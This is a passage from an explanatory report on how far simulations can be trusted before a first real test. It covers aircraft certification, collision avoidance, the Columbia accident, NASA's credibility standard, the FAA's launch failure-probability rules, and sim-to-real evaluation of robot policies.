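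A more basic problem is that U, like the Monte Carlo analysis of Dragonfly's descent, covers only the uncertainties that engineers thought to include. According to the book, a ratio above 1 leaves room for "unknown unknowns", which are likely to be very small. They may be small for a familiar helicopter at a slightly higher altitude, but not for the airless Titan simulator. The ratio is most useful when the physics is well understood and only the precision of the prediction is in question.

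### Two attempts to extrapolate

The book applies the confidence ratio to a rule that a helicopter must remain controllable near the ground in winds of at least 17 knots from any direction. The pilot holds the nose steady with pedals that control the tail rotor. In the worst case, a wind from the right leaves little pedal travel in reserve. Engineers compare predicted and measured pedal positions at lower altitudes, then extrapolate the trend in uncertainty to higher ones. At 11,000 feet the ratio falls below 1, so the applicant has to accept a lower take-off weight at that altitude, improve the model or gather more flight data.

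The method is useful here because it shows where the simulation stops being good enough. But it relies on extrapolating the trend in the uncertainty. If the airflow around the tail rotor changes qualitatively at some altitude, measurements from lower altitudes may not reveal it.

In another example, a swaying and yawing motion has to die away quickly enough for flight on instruments. At 3,000 feet and 120 knots, the motion was just outside the limit in the simulation but just inside it in flight tests. Increasing the simulation's yaw damping by 10% brought it within the chosen tolerance, and the engineers then applied the same correction at 10,000 feet. Padfield and colleagues note that an applicant would still need to explain why the damping had been too low. Without an explanation, nobody can say whether 10% is also the right correction in the thinner air at 10,000 feet.

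Much work remains before simulation alone can earn full certification credit. Certification by simulation also depends on the applicant's skill, which takes time to build. The University of Liverpool's *Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation and Analysis* course, planned for June 2026, had 20 places.

### Automatic landing

Simulation already provides most of the statistical evidence for some systems whose failures are too rare to count in flight. Automatic landing systems, for example, land airliners in fog when the pilots can hardly see the runway. The FAA's 1999 advisory circular AC 120-28D limited the chance of each of several kinds of bad landing to one in a million. These include touching down less than 200 feet past the start of the runway, more than 2,700 feet past it, or with the outer wheels more than 70 feet from the centreline.

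Measuring such small probabilities directly would take millions of real landings. Manufacturers instead simulate many landings, drawing the wind, turbulence, aircraft weight and radio guidance errors at random. They then make far fewer real landings to check that the touchdown points scatter as the simulator predicts.

A simplified calculation shows how much this check matters. Suppose an aircraft's outer wheels are 18 feet from its middle, so it can land up to 52 feet off the centreline. If its sideways errors follow a bell curve centred on the runway, their standard deviation must be no more than about 10.6 feet to meet the one-in-a-million limit on landing farther out. A hundred real landings would determine the standard deviation to within about 14%. If the simulator predicted 10.6 feet but the true figure were 14% larger, landings more than 52 feet off the centreline would be about 18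 times as likely as predicted.

A flight programme can confirm typical behaviour quite well but leave rare failures uncertain. It also cannot show that the errors follow a bell curve far from the centre, where unusual events matter most. In November 2011, for example, a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 left the runway at Munich during an automatic landing, after an aircraft taking off had disturbed the guidance beam. No number of simulated landings with an undisturbed beam would have revealed this risk. Authorities deal with it partly through rules that keep other aircraft away from the beam in poor visibility, which in effect makes real conditions match the engineers' assumptions.

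### Simulated near-collisions

Real tests are even less informative for collision-avoidance systems, because nobody can put large numbers of airliners on collision courses to measure how often they avoid each other. ACAS X is a family of such systems developed for the FAA, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory did much of the design. The version for airliners succeeds TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers used a probabilistic model of how aircraft move to calculate the best advice for each situation in advance, and stored the results in a large table.

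To test the logic, engineers generate encounters from statistical models that they have built from radar recordings of real traffic. They simulate each encounter with and without the system, and count the near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The main measure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near-collision with the system) / P(near-collision without it)

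Suppose a million simulated encounters produce 2,000 near-collisions without the system and 200 with it. The risk ratio is 0.1, so the system reduces the risk by 90%. Engineers also need to know how many of the 200 the system caused. If 40 of them happened in encounters that would otherwise have ended safely, the system prevented 1,840 and caused 40. Those 40 matter because a system can lower the average risk while creating a new danger in particular situations.

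With 200 events, chance alone would typically shift the risk ratio by about 7%. A larger simulation would reduce that error but would not correct a wrong assumption about the pilots. If one crew in five ignored the advice, and those encounters were as dangerous as they would have been without the system, the risk ratio would be 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28, almost three times as high. A crew did go against the advice over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, following an air traffic controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was telling them to climb. They collided with an airliner whose crew was following TCAS, and 71 people died.

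Averages can also hide specific errors in the logic. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues proved mathematically when an ACAS X advisory is safe under a simplified model of flight. They then checked the table in a development version and found situations where its advice conflicted with the proven conditions. Random encounters might rarely include those situations.

The FAA began flying a prototype in 2013. Flights can show whether the sensors track other aircraft properly and whether pilots find the advice usable, and engineers can compare these results with the simulator's assumptions. But the risk ratio comes from simulation, and it is believable because the radar recordings show how often different kinds of encounter occur. A maker with an equally good flight simulator but no such records could say how the system handles a given encounter, but not how much it reduces the overall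 risk.

### When the test itself is the danger

A real test includes physics that nobody thought to model, but it isn't always better evidence than a simulation because it usually involves only one aircraft on particular days. If a maker relies on tests alone for a part with no backup to carry its load, the FAA requires higher test loads to allow for variation in the material. For metals, it accepts a factor of 1.15. Juan Alonso, an aerospace engineer at Stanford, told Aerospace America that small variations in wind, temperature or the shape of a wing's leading edge can also affect a flight test's result. He still considers flight tests less uncertain than today's simulations.

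The more serious objection is that a test can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. On 2 April 2011, Gulfstream was testing its new G650 business jet at Roswell, New Mexico. The crew were practising a take-off with one engine at idle to imitate an engine failure. Just after lift-off, the right wing stalled, the aircraft rolled and its wingtip struck the runway. The two pilots and two flight test engineers died.

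The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Gulfstream had overestimated the angle at which the wing would stall close to the ground. It also found that Gulfstream had set too low a target for the take-off safety speed, which an aircraft needs to climb safely on one engine. The aircraft had kept exceeding this target in earlier tests. The team tried to meet it by changing how the pilots raised the nose, without finding out why the aircraft was exceeding it.

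The crash was partly a failure of analysis, so it does not show that simulation is safer than testing. A simulator using Gulfstream's estimate of the stall angle would have shown the wing still flying. But the NTSB concluded that a simulation or other physics-based analysis could have shown that the target speeds were unachievable, even with the new technique. That finding would have removed the reason for flying so close to the stall, even if the simulator predicted the stall incorrectly. A simulation can therefore prevent a fatal test without earning certification credit. This use is called de-risking, and it is the lowest of the rotorcraft scheme's four levels of influence, where the scheme requires the least confidence in the simulation.

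Gulfstream also had flight data that contradicted its estimate of the stall angle. The G650 had rolled unexpectedly on two earlier test flights, and the NTSB found that the company had not investigated these events adequately. If it had, it could have corrected the estimate before anyone flew the manoeuvre again. When a test contradicts the analysis that makes the next test look safe, engineers should resolve the disagreement before they fly again.

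## What is required when the first full test is the mission itself?

Gulfstream could have grounded the G650 until it understood the unexpected rolls. Engineers can't always pause like this with a spacecraft. They can test many of its parts on the ground, but only the mission combines launch, flight and re-entry. When NASA needs a mission to succeed, it grades the simulation evidence. The FAA, which also licenses commercial launches, instead assumes a new rocket may well fail and limits the harm to the public if it does.

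### Columbia and the Crater model

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day, when Columbia was in orbit. It was due to return on 1 February, and they had to decide before then whether its heat shield could still survive re-entry, which nobody could rehearse or reverse.

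Boeing analysts estimated that the foam struck Columbia at about 750 feet a second and measured either 20 by 20 by 2 inches or 20 by 16 by 6 inches. They put these figures into Crater, a mathematical model that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the tiles on the shuttle's underside. Engineers had calibrated Crater with pieces of about 3 cubic inches. The larger foam estimate, 1,920 cubic inches, is 640 times that size. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, whose account Spaceflight Now reproduces, put the true ratio at about 400.

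Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium airframe to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result because the model did not account for a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile, and because it had predicted deeper damage than actually occurred in tests with small debris. The first reason was fair, but the second relied on tests with debris such as chips of ice, while the foam was the size of a small suitcase. The board wrote that "Crater's precision is unknown" outside its validated limits, so the model may have understated the damage from the foam.

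Crater's warning concerned the wrong part of the wing. The foam had broken through the leading edge, which is made of reinforced carbon-carbon panels. For these panels the team used a similar model, which engineers had calibrated with ice in 1984. It predicted that debris would penetrate a panel at any angle above 15 degrees, and in one of the paths the team considered, the foam hit the leading edge at 21 degrees. Foam is less dense than ice, so the team judged that the panel would hold. Some engineers were uneasy about this extrapolation, but nobody analyzed the panels further.

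Columbia broke up during re-entry, and its seven crew members died. That July, investigators fired a similar block of foam at a real panel and made a hole about 16 inches across.

Both times, the engineers started with an alarming prediction from a model used outside its domain of validation and reasoned their way to a reassuring one. They were right to distrust the prediction, but that gave them no evidence that the wing was sound. Only real data could have settled the matter. Engineers asked for images of the wing in orbit, and managers declined to request them. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, said of possible damage that "there is not much we can do about it". The board later judged that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis might have been feasible.

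Managers also relied on a poor precedent. On an earlier flight, STS-112, a piece of foam of similar size had come off the tank and the shuttle had returned safely. But that piece had hit a booster rocket, not the wing, and managers did not examine the difference.

### How NASA now grades a simulation

The board also found that nobody had fully presented the analysis's assumptions and uncertainties to the managers. The engineer who ran Crater had formal training but had used the tool only twice before, as Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues report in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*. A NASA review group, the Diaz Team, then called for an agency-wide standard.

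After the accident, while preparing the shuttle to fly again, NASA spent tens of millions of dollars on a chain of linked models, in which errors in one feed into the next. An independent task group found that NASA had not tested the models' sensitivity to their inputs or included any data from past flights in them. It also found that NASA had not planned verification and validation until the end.

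NASA issued the standard in 2008. The current edition, NASA-STD-7009B, dates from March 2024 and has 43 requirements. They specify what engineers must do and communicate, but not how, because, as Blattnig and colleagues explain, one document could not prescribe methods for fields as different as airflow and radiation. The 2026 handbook gives practical advice and examples, including the solar-array comparison described earlier.

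NASA first considers how serious the decision is and how much the simulation influences it, the same two factors that the EU uses for automated cars. Under the sample matrix in the 2008 edition of NASA's standard, the standard did not apply to a simulation with negligible influence, however serious the decision. If an error could be catastrophic, it applied to a simulation with even moderate influence.

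Engineers then grade each of the eleven credibility factors from 0 to 4. Until 2024 they did this in a single assessment. NASA has now split it in two, one for the simulator's capability and one for a particular set of results:

| Capability of the simulator | Results for a particular use |
|---|---|
| Origin of the data behind the model | Fit between this use and the permitted uses |
| Verification | Origin of the input data |
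| Validation | Description of the uncertainty |
| Technical review of the development | Robustness of the results |
| Management of the development | Technical review of the analysis |
| | Management of the use |

Crater shows why separate grades are useful. Its tests with small debris might have earned it a respectable grade for validation. But the 2003 analysis would have scored badly on whether the model was being used as permitted, because the foam was hundreds of times bigger than the debris in those tests. A single overall grade could have obscured this mismatch because the model's test record was good.

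Since 2008, the standard has also required analysts to tell the decision maker how uncertain a result is, or to state that they have no estimate. They must add explicit warnings if, for example, they used the model outside its limits or broke one of its assumptions. The current edition shows how to present the grades in bar charts and radar plots, which make a single weak factor easy to spot.

However, NASA sets no universal pass mark. Each programme defines its own acceptance criteria, and a Technical Authority, an official whom the programme does not fund, must approve them. The programme therefore cannot set the threshold alone, whereas a car maker largely can under the EU's rules. But the official and the programme's staff all work for NASA, and the standard is mandatory for a programme only if NASA's directives for that programme require it.

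The standard also lets an official accept the lower validation grades that come with a first mission, but it makes it much harder to accept them unknowingly, as Columbia's managers did.

### Starting from other rockets' failures

The FAA requires a launch company to estimate the probability that its vehicle will fail (14 CFR § 450.131, in the eCFR's *Safety Requirements*). If a vehicle or stage has flown fewer than twice, the estimate must account for all previous flights of vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". After two flights, it must also account for the vehicle's own record. Since March 2026, the FAA has issued all its launch and re-entry licences under Part 450, which includes this rule (FAA, 2026).

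A company could instead estimate the failure probability of each part and combine them, or simulate thousands of launches. The FAA's draft guidance, *Probability of Failure Analysis*, accepts such bottom-up methods as inputs only if the results are consistent with the flight record. It warns that a vehicle's real reliability is typically far lower than its makers intended, at least until the system is very mature. If a company's simulations showed a 2% chance of failure but comparable newcomers had failed on 28% of their flights, the company could not simply use the 2%. Engineering data are more useful for distributing the total failure probability across the phases of flight. For instance, a company that has tested its engines thoroughly but has little experience separating stages might assign more of the risk to separation.

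The guidance is still a draft. The FAA's *Advisory Circular No. 450.131-1, Probability of Failure* (2025) announced it in August and invited comments until 24 September. The FAA's list of issued guidance, *Commercial Space Advisory Circulars (ACs)*, does not include a final version. The regulation is in force, but companies may propose other ways to comply.

The draft's example divides the first two flights of new vehicles by new operators into three groups, according to whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the vehicle used a brand-new engine. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the FAA's figures using the method explained under the table.

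| Group | Failures | Flights | Observed failure rate | Estimated probability | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 67 | 28% | 29% | 19–40% |
| High | 10 | 14 | 71% | 70% | 45–90% |
| Medium | 4 | 27 | 15% | 16% | 5–31% |
| Low | 5 | 26 | 19% | 20% | 8–37% |

Fourteen flights cannot fix a failure rate precisely. The FAA therefore uses a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible value p of the true failure probability is. After r failures and s successes, the height of the curve is proportional to

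p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1), where α = r + 0.5 and β = s + 0.5

The extra halves come from the Jeffreys prior, a standard assumption about p before any data arrive. It acts like half a failure and half a success, so it matters less as flights accumulate. The average of the distribution is α/(α + β), which is 19.5/68, or 28.7%, for all 67 flights and 10.5/15, or 70%, for the high group. Simulated launches do not count as successes here, so running more of them does not change the estimate.

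The FAA also defines failure more broadly than a company's customers might. A rocket that delivers its satellite still counts as a failure if it drops debris outside the planned area, or if it had a fault that could have endangered the public on another mission. But this analysis does not count satellites that reach the right orbit and then do not work, which their owners would consider failures.

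The risk of a first flight has long depended heavily on the developer's experience. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) covers the first and second launches of new rockets worldwide from 1980 to 2002. Developers who had never launched successfully failed in 8 of 11 attempts, and experienced ones failed in 5 of 18.

For such flights the guide recommended a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the chance of failure, the upper end of a 60% confidence interval. This works out at about 86% for the newcomers and 40% for the experienced developers. Successful flights lowered a company's estimate, to 28% for the third launch after two successes and no failures, and to 9% for the ninth after eight successes.

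The newer draft generally keeps other companies' flights in the calculation even after the vehicle has its own record. This makes the estimate more stable but slower to respond to new results. If all 67 newcomer flights counted in full, eight straight successes would lower the estimate only from 28.7% to 25.7% (19.5/76). The estimate therefore depends heavily on which flights count as similar and how much weight they get.

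### Who decides which rockets are similar?

Every rocket belongs to many reference classes. A new company with a new engine could compare its rocket with all newcomers' rockets, only those with new engines, or rockets of the same size. In the FAA's example, switching from one of these classes to another changes the estimate from 29% to 70%. A narrower class resembles the new rocket more closely but contains fewer flights. The FAA acknowledged this tradeoff in 2005. It listed five factors that might make two launches similar, including the country and the team's experience, but added that dividing so little data by all five might be impractical.

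A company can choose the class that gives the answer it wants. To prevent this, the draft guidance requires a logical reason for each criterion, so a company could not, for example, separate every fourth flight from the rest. It also says the company should show that the criterion makes a statistical difference, by comparing the beta distributions of the resulting groups against a numerical threshold. In the example, the FAA treats the high group as distinct because its curve hardly overlaps with the others, but does not separate the medium and low groups, whose curves overlap heavily.

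The case for separating the high group is strong. Its failure rate was 71%, compared with 17% (nine failures) for the other 53 flights. But the overlap between the low and medium groups does not prove that they are alike. Given these figures, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the low group's true failure rate is higher than the medium group's. With only 26 or 27 flights in each group, the test would usually miss even a real difference of ten percentage points.

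The test also cannot determine which criteria a company should try. A company that tried twenty irrelevant criteria at a 5% threshold could expect about one to look significant by chance. According to the FAA's *Guidance on Submitting an Application for a Part 450 Vehicle Operator License*, also a draft, the agency discusses the method with a company before accepting its application. This provides limited protection, because much of the launch record is public and the company can work out in advance what result each class would give. The requirement for a logical reason is therefore the more important safeguard, and it depends on a reviewer's judgement.

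According to the draft, a company's earlier flights also become less relevant or irrelevant when it makes certain changes to its own rocket. These include a much larger structure, a different type of propulsion, a switch from piloted to autonomous control, major changes to heat-shield materials, and a new combination of stages that have flown before but never together. The FAA cites SpaceX's Falcon 1 and two early versions of its Falcon 9 as examples of significant upgrades. Refining the guidance software or redesigning a joint usually does not make past flights less relevant.

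The company can weight old flights between 0, for no similarity, and 1, for full equivalence. Suppose the previous version failed once in 20 flights. At full weight, and ignoring other companies' rockets, the new version's estimated chance of failure is 1.5/21, or about 7%. At a weight of 0.1, the old record counts as 0.1 failures in two flights, and the estimate becomes 0.6/3, or 20%. A company that makes a major redesign therefore loses most of the credit for its 19 successes, even if its engineers are confident that the new version is better.

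The FAA is stricter about repairs. When a company fixes the cause of a failure, the FAA regards the fix as normal development and keeps the failure in the company's record. Engineers usually fix what went wrong, so if every company could remove the failures it had fixed, nearly all failures would disappear. The FAA may give a failure less weight if there is enough evidence that the fix works.

The draft also includes a check for estimates that are too low. After a failure, the company counts the flights since the previous one. It should reconsider its method if

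N < 1/(1.5 × P)

where N is the number of flights between the two failures and P is the failure probability that it had predicted. For a prediction of 5%, the limit is 13.3 flights. This check is easily triggered. If the true probability were exactly 5%, there would still be a 49% chance that the next failure came within 13 flights. The FAA describes it as a checkpoint, and an alarm is a reason to look at the method again but weak evidence that it is wrong.

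### Limiting the harm instead of proving reliability

A rocket with a 28% chance of failure may get a licence, because section 450.101 limits the risk to the public and not the probability of failure. For each launch, the expected number of casualties among the general public must not exceed 0.0001, an average of one casualty per 10,000 launches. The risk to any one member of the public must not exceed one in a million. Higher limits apply to people who work at neighbouring sites.

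If casualties can occur only when the rocket fails, then

expected casualties = P(failure) × expected casualties given failure

If a rocket has a 28% chance of failure, the expected casualties given failure must stay below 0.0001/0.28, or about 0.00036. With a 71% chance, the limit is about 0.00014. Even a rocket certain to fail could fly if its failure would cause no more than 0.0001 expected casualties.

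These limits are strict, but a company can meet them by choosing where the rocket flies. Suppose the debris from a failure would injure anyone within a total area of 1,000 square metres. A failure over land with one person per square kilometre would then cause 0.001 expected casualties, which is too high for either rocket. With one person per ten square kilometres, the figure is 0.0001, which is low enough for both. Over a town with 1,000 people per square kilometre, it is 1. A route over the ocean can reduce expected casualties a thousandfold, whereas halving a rocket's failure probability may take years and only doubles the number permitted.

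The cap also makes the choice of reference class less important. If a company uses the class with a 28% failure rate when the one with 71% would be more accurate, it understates the risk by a factor of 2.5, but a launch whose route leaves a tenfold margin still stays under the cap.

Because the main limit applies to an average, a launch can meet it and still risk a rare disaster. For example, a failure that has a 2% chance of happening and would cause 0.004 expected casualties adds only 0.00008 to the total. Section 450.101 therefore has a separate requirement for areas that the company does not control. The company can show that no reasonably foreseeable kind of failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties there, however unlikely the failure is. It can instead use a flight abort system, which ends the flight before a stray rocket threatens a populated area, or show that the vehicle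 has demonstrated enough reliability. A new rocket has no such record, so in practice it has to meet the 0.001 limit or use an abort system.

With an abort system, much of the evidence for safety can come from testing a smaller device instead of the whole rocket. Engineers can't rehearse a complete launch on the ground, but they can repeatedly test radio receivers, batteries and explosive charges. The regulation sets stricter requirements for the abort system where a failure could cause more than 0.01 expected casualties, and it requires companies to allow for the possibility that the abort system fails.

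Simulation is still essential, but its purpose is now to estimate the danger to people if the rocket fails. A company models how the rocket might veer off course, where it would break up, how the wind would carry the pieces and how many people are below. It normally simulates hundreds of malfunctioning trajectories or more for each phase of flight. It then has to show that its method gives results "consistent with or more conservative than" those of past mishaps, tests or other valid benchmarks, such as more detailed models. Predicting where debris will fall is difficult, but it is easier than predicting that thousands of new parts will all work together the first time. There is also more real data to draw on, since other rockets have broken up in flight.

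An abort system also helps with malfunctions that nobody thought to simulate, because it can respond when a rocket leaves its permitted path, whatever the cause. It does not help if the fault also disables the system or causes harm while the rocket is still on that path.

The limits on public risk also don't protect the people on board or the cargo. A launch can meet these limits and still have a 71% chance of destroying its satellite, a risk the owner can choose to take. The limits would not have helped Columbia's crew, whose survival depended on the wing. Limiting the harm works only if the vehicle can fail away from the people who need protection. When those people are on board, or would be affected wherever it failed, engineers have to show that the vehicle itself is likely enough to work.

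## How well does simulation predict what robots do, and what do robot rules ask?

Robot safety rules follow much the same principle as the FAA's launch limits, although a robot in a factory or home can't fail over an empty ocean as a rocket can. The rules limit the harm a failure can do and require little evidence about how often the robot will fail. None of the main rules appears to contain a procedure for assessing a simulator's credibility, like the EU's for automated cars or NASA's for spacecraft. However, robotics researchers have measured how well simulators predict what real robots do, often by running the same control software on simulated and real robots.

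### Limits, guards and tests on site

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) will apply to new machinery in the EU from 20 January 2027. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour", such as those that use machine learning, must have control systems that keep them within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. Software that performs a safety function must also allow its safety-related decisions to be recorded.

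An outside body must assess six categories of machinery, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. One category is safety components that rely on self-evolving machine learning, such as a learned system that detects people and stops the machine. Many new robots use a learned policy, a program that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The requirement depends on what the learned software does. A policy that only chooses how to pick up a box does not put the robot in this category if a conventional controller enforces the robot's speed limit and emergency stop.

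ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, came out in a new edition in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, or robot cell. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) relies on inherently safe design, protective measures, safety functions, and verification and validation. Here validation mainly means checking that the robot or cell meets its safety requirements, not that a simulator matches reality. Part 2 has a 34-page annex of methods for these checks, according to Validas' *ISO 10218*. Engineers often simulate a cell to plan its layout, but they still have to check the fences, sensors and stops once they have installed it. (The standard excludes medical robots, and regulators of medical devices have their own guidance on simulation.)

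Where people and robots share a space, engineers can limit the robot's force. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for collaborative robots, lists maximum forces for different parts of the body, such as 140 newtons for a hand trapped against a surface. Engineers can also make the robot stop before anyone reaches it. Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 1 metre per second. If the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes steadily for 0.3 seconds, the person covers 0.64 metres and the robot 0.25. The robot must start to react when they are at least 0.89 metres apart, plus a margin for sensor error. Engineers can measure the reaction and braking times on the real robot, and they don't need to predict what its policy would have done next.

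ISO 13482 takes a similar approach to personal care robots, with protective measures and practical tests. Humanoids are harder to make safe because cutting the power, the usual emergency response, can make them fall on someone. ISO has begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance.

### How to measure agreement with reality

Suppose researchers run several policies on a real robot and in a simulator, and record each policy's success rate in both. The Pearson correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely the two sets of rates follow a straight line. It is 1 if the points fall exactly on a rising line and about 0 if there is no linear relationship.

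A second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), penalises a simulator for putting policies in the wrong order:

MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × [1 if the simulator orders i and j wrongly, otherwise 0]

N is the number of policies and R is a policy's real success rate. For each policy, the formula takes the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. The MMRV is the average of these differences. If the real success rates are 20%, 50% and 60%, and the simulator swaps the last two, the MMRV is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.07. Swapping two policies that perform almost equally well adds little to the MMRV.

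Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) introduced this measure in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, along with SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for two common robots. They tuned the simulated arm until it followed the same paths as the real one when given the same commands. They also pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and matched the objects' surfaces to real ones. Over about 1,500 paired episodes, policies that did well in reality usually did well in SIMPLER. For six policies on one of the robots, r averaged 0.92 and the MMRV averaged 0.06 across three kinds of task.

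### Newer policies and better scenes

These figures did not hold for newer policies and a different robot. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with reality, using five recent vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which follow written instructions. The comparison covers nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones that varied in scene appearance, layout, instruction wording and objects. SIMPLER's average correlation with the real results was only 0.40, against 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.79 for REALM, two newer simulators. SIMPLER's domain of validation is therefore limited by the policies and robots in the original comparison, as well as by the tasks.

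The rankings from real runs in this comparison are uncertain because each policy had only five runs per task for each kind of variation, or about 45 over all nine tasks. If a policy succeeds half the time, its measured success rate would typically be off by about 7 percentage points, enough to reverse the order of two similar policies.

Copying real scenes more closely can improve the match between simulation and reality. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned short videos of real rooms into simulated ones by representing each scene as many small coloured discs. They ran each policy 20 times in each of six real scenes and 50 times in each simulated counterpart. The correlation between simulated and real results averaged 0.9, and was 0.81 in the worst scene. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% in LIBERO, a popular older benchmark, even though some performed well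 in reality and others badly.

Jain and colleagues also tested where the remaining gap came from. A policy's performance did not drop when they gave it real images and simulated the arm's movements, but it fell by about 25% over three tasks when they gave it simulated images and let the real arm move. The policy was apparently reacting to small visual differences, such as missing shadows, that a person might not notice.

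To reduce this problem, they first trained each policy briefly on examples from other simulated scenes. Without this step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately, and too much training weakened it again. The training makes comparisons more reliable, but the policy tested in the simulator is then a modified copy, and anyone licensing a robot would want evidence about the version that will run on it.

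A large simulated benchmark can also have very little real-world evidence behind it. Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobotArena ∞*, collected 8,749 human judgements of which of two simulated robots did better. They compared the simulation with reality on one task, putting a carrot on a plate, with three policies. Two policies succeeded in both settings and one failed in both. Coin tosses would have matched all three real results one time in eight.

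### Simulators that learn from video

Physics simulators need a model of every object, and they struggle with liquids, cloth and other soft materials. A learned world model instead uses patterns in its training data to predict what the robot's cameras will see after each movement. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) adapts Google's video generator Veo 2 to do this. The policy chooses a movement, the model generates the resulting views from four cameras, and the policy responds to those views.

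Researchers tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged whether each eight-second episode succeeded. Including tests in altered scenes, they ran more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. It sometimes made objects appear from nowhere and had difficulty simulating contact between the robot and small objects.

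Other world models have the opposite bias. In *MiraBench* (2026), a model was told that a robot would fail to lift a milk carton, but generated a video of a successful lift. Such models learn mostly from successful demonstrations, so they may show the robot succeeding whatever it does.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured this bias by altering successful sequences of movements, for example by loosening the grip or releasing an object early. They then ran the altered sequences to see which failed. On 484 failures in a physics simulator, a world model trained on standard data predicted success 80% of the time. Further training on altered sequences, both failed and successful, reduced this to an average of 38% across four retrained models.

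In the main comparison, the retrained model also wrongly predicted failure for 38% of the successes, up from 31%. On another set of tasks, the model wrongly predicted success for only 2.5% of the sequences that failed, but it predicted failure for 99% of those that succeeded. A model can therefore have a low rate of false predictions of success because it predicts failure for nearly everything.

Xu and colleagues repeated the test on a physical arm that moved a cup. When the model was trained only on successful demonstrations, its predictions for 27 of 30 real failures looked more like successes. Adding the altered sequences to the training data reduced that number to 10. This is a large improvement, but predictions from a model that misses a third of known failures are still weak evidence that an action is safe.

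### The right order with the wrong failure rates

Two of SIMPLER's tasks show how a simulator can rank three policies correctly and still misstate how often they succeed. In one, the robot puts an eggplant in a basket, and in the other it puts a spoon on a towel. Li and colleagues reported these success rates:

| Policy | Eggplant, real | Eggplant, simulated | Spoon, real | Spoon, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
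| RT-1-X | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Octo-Base | 23% | 43% | 33% | 13% |
| Octo-Small | 43% | 57% | 42% | 47% |

The simulator ranks the policies correctly on both tasks, so the MMRV is zero. For the eggplant, r is 0.99, but the simulator puts Octo-Base's failure rate at 57%, when the real rate was 77%. For the spoon, it greatly underrates Octo-Base and slightly overrates Octo-Small, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not correct both.

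Neither measure is meant to detect this kind of error. The MMRV compares only the order of the simulated rates, and r does not change if every simulated rate is raised by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number. Suppose three policies fail 10%, 5% and 1% of the time on real robots, and a simulator predicts 1%, 0.5% and 0.1%. The simulator scores perfectly on both measures while understating every failure rate tenfold.

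A developer can rely on this simulator to pick the best of the three policies. Li and colleagues said their aim was to compare policies, not to reproduce their real performance exactly. But licensing an action means comparing one policy with a fixed limit, and the best available policy may still be too dangerous. If an authority allows at most one failure in 200 attempts, even the best policy, which fails once in 100, would wrongly pass in this simulator.

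The direction of the error also varies between simulators. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points below the real ones, while *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports slightly higher scores in simulation than in reality. An authority therefore can't assume that simulation underestimates real success. With enough paired trials, engineers can estimate a simulator's bias and combine simulated and real results in one estimate, but before a first action they have no real trials of that action.

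Ranking can help with licensing if one of the policies already has an acceptable real-world record. If a simulator reliably ranks a new policy above that one, the new policy should be acceptable too. The UN rule on stability control uses similar reasoning for variants of a tested car. But this works only if the ranking holds for the kind of failure that matters, since a faster policy might complete more tasks and also hit people harder.

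### Task success is not safety

These comparisons mostly measure whether the robot completed its task, or how far it got. *R2S-Eval* (2026) points out that a simple success rate discards other details of the robot's behaviour. Jain and colleagues gave partial credit for steps such as reaching a sponge, lifting it and moving it into a pan, but deducted nothing for damage along the way.

Such scores may not show that a policy is dangerous to run, as a footnote in Li and colleagues' results illustrates. In the real drawer tests, the operators stopped one policy after two runs because it might have damaged the robot. The results list its real success rate as 0%, the same score it would have received for harmlessly missing the handle every time. Its success rate in SIMPLER was 14%, which doesn't indicate the danger either.

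Choromanski and colleagues looked for unsafe behaviour by using an image editor to add hazards to pictures of real scenes, then running a policy in the video model. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. It also followed an instruction to close a laptop with a pair of scissors still inside, which could break the screen. When the researchers recreated these situations with real props, the robot behaved the same way.

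This is a good use for an imperfect simulator, because researchers can check each suspected hazard on a real robot. However, they reported examples rather than a rate, so the results do not show how often the policy behaves unsafely or how many hazards the search missed. The laptop case also shows a gap in the physical limits that robot rules rely on, because a robot can close a laptop slowly, gently and within its permitted space and still break the screen.

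## When have simulations been right or wrong about a first real attempt?

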